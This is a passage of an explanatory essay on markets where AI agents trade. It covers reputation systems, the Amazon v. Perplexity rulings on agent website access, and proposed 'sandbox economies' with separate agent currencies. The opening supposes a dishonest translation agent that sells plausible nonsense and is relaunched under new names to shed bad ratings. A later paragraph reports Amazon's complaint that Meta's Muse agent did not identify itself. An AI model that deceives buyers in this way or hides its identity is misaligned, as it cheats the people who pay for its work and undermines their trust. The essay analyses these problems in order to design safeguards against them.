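Suppose an honest translator spends 30 cents on each translation and sells it for 40. A dishonest one charges the same price for plausible nonsense that costs almost nothing to produce, and completes 50 orders before bad ratings drive buyers away. It makes $20 on those orders, while the honest translator would have made $5. Its owner then starts again with a new copy under a new name. If new sellers get orders as easily as established ones, cheating is more profitable unless each new name costs more than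 $15.

The market could charge every new seller a $15 fee, but an honest translator would need 150 orders to earn it back. A refundable deposit would cost honest sellers much less, but a person or agent who understands Korean would have to decide which sellers lose their deposits.

Buyers could also pay newcomers less until they have proved themselves. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that some distrust of newcomers is hard to avoid when participants can easily change their names, even though it also hurts honest newcomers. Such distrust would make it harder for a new specialist to enter the market, however good its translations were.

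Attaching the record to the owner would deal with much of the problem. If every copy's credential named the same company, a new copy would inherit the company's bad ratings, and registering another company usually costs more than $15. Honest owners would benefit too. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino point out that agents can be exact replicas, so the bookkeeping agent's record is good evidence about the copy it starts in January, provided both use the same model and instructions.

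### Whether a website can refuse an agent

A translator that advertises to agents wants their business, but the bookkeeping agent may also need to collect invoices from a supplier that doesn't want agents on its website. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity has become an important test of what website owners can do about unwanted agents.

The Assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that temporary stays prevented the order from taking effect.

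On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order. The decision depended on how the Assistant works, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but do not contact Amazon's servers. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's argument could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

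The ruling may not protect the bookkeeping agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that the result could differ for an agent that has more autonomy or that contacts the website directly from its company's servers. The bookkeeping agent fits both descriptions, since nobody directs each visit and it runs on rented servers.

The ruling also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks whether this exposes users to legal claims instead. If every website could enforce its own ban, a person might have to read each site's terms before sending an agent there. But a site's owner may have good reasons for a ban, such as defending its servers against attacks.

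The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, because Amazon's customers had agreed to conditions that forbid unauthorised agents. Amazon also complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords.

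On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that a federal judge's latest ruling had dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

For now, a company can block agents from its website technically and forbid them in its terms, but it may not be able to use hacking law against an agent that works through the user's own browser. The incentive for agents to identify themselves is therefore mixed, because a credential would reassure companies that accept agents but make it easier for companies like Amazon to block them.

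### Which rules a market needs

One way to identify the essential rules is to ask whether agents acting for two strangers would trade without them. The answer depends on the price of the job. A company might risk forty cents on an anonymous translation agent, but it probably wouldn't pay an anonymous tax agent $4,000.

| Rule | Could a market work without it? | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's contracts bind its principal | Only for small purchases where payment and delivery are almost simultaneous | Well established in the US |
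| A buyer can identify the seller's owner or withhold payment | Only for cheap work or sellers with reliable records | Tools exist, but using them is mostly optional |
| Agents can use the websites their work requires | Only if enough sites choose to admit them | Disputed in court |
| Buyers can get refunds when their agents choose badly | Yes, but buyers would bear more losses | Mostly depends on the seller and payment method |
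| Every agent has a registered owner | Yes, but fraud would be easier | Not a general requirement |
| Agents have equal budgets or a separate currency | Yes, but the market might be less fair or less stable | A proposal |

Private arrangements can replace some of these rules. A platform could guarantee translations, much as the clearing house guarantees E-mini payments, and recover its losses from sellers who deliver bad ones. It would still need enforceable contracts with its sellers, so it could not replace the first rule in the table.

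The most basic legal rule already exists for agents with owners. Many of the missing rules would mainly protect customers, and a market can grow for years even if its customers aren't treated well.

### Separating agent markets from the human economy

Tomašev and colleagues worry about problems that no rule for individual contracts would prevent, such as a crash that spreads from agents to everyone else. They propose designing "sandbox economies", which are agent markets partly separate from the human economy. "Permeability" is their term for how easily events on one side can affect the other. In a fully permeable market, agents take part in the ordinary economy, and they think current trends lead roughly to such a market. Payments through x402 fit this description, because agents pay in dollar stablecoins.

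Giving agents their own currency can make a market less permeable. Suppose the bookkeeping company buys 100 credits a month for $100, and its agent can spend nothing else. If a fault makes the agent buy the same translation thousands of times, the company loses at most $100. People could supervise the exchange of credits for dollars even if they couldn't supervise each deal. Limits on this exchange might also slow the spread of a crash.

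The same limits would make ordinary business harder. Suppose the translator earns 400 credits a day and needs $300 a day for computing. If it can exchange only 200 credits a day for dollars, it can't pay its computing bill unless the supplier accepts credits. Raising the limit would solve this but also let a crisis spread faster. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless.

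Tomašev and colleagues also want a separate currency to make agent markets fairer. People with better agents may get better deals, as happened in Project Deal. Following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, the researchers suggest giving every user the same number of credits to bid for shared resources, such as computing power. Ideally, nobody would then prefer another person's purchases and leftover credits to their own. If two people's assistants want the same holiday flat, one could give way in return for credits and spend them on something its user cares about more.

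Equal credits would not remove every advantage, because a better agent may bid more skilfully, and people without agents might have no say. Equal credits also seem better suited to sharing a public resource than to ordinary trade, because a bookkeeping company with two hundred clients needs more translations than one with two.

Getting anyone to join may be the hardest part. Permeability depends on what everyone does, so no single company can control it. A translator that accepts only credits would lose customers to one that accepts dollars, which gives each seller a reason to stay outside. Governments or large platforms would probably have to impose the separation. Tomašev and colleagues expect the rules to differ between sectors, and high-risk sectors may require agents to pass tests in a sealed market first. A tax authority could require this of agents that file returns but not of translators,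 though that would exempt the kind of agent whose work led to the café's $900 penalty.
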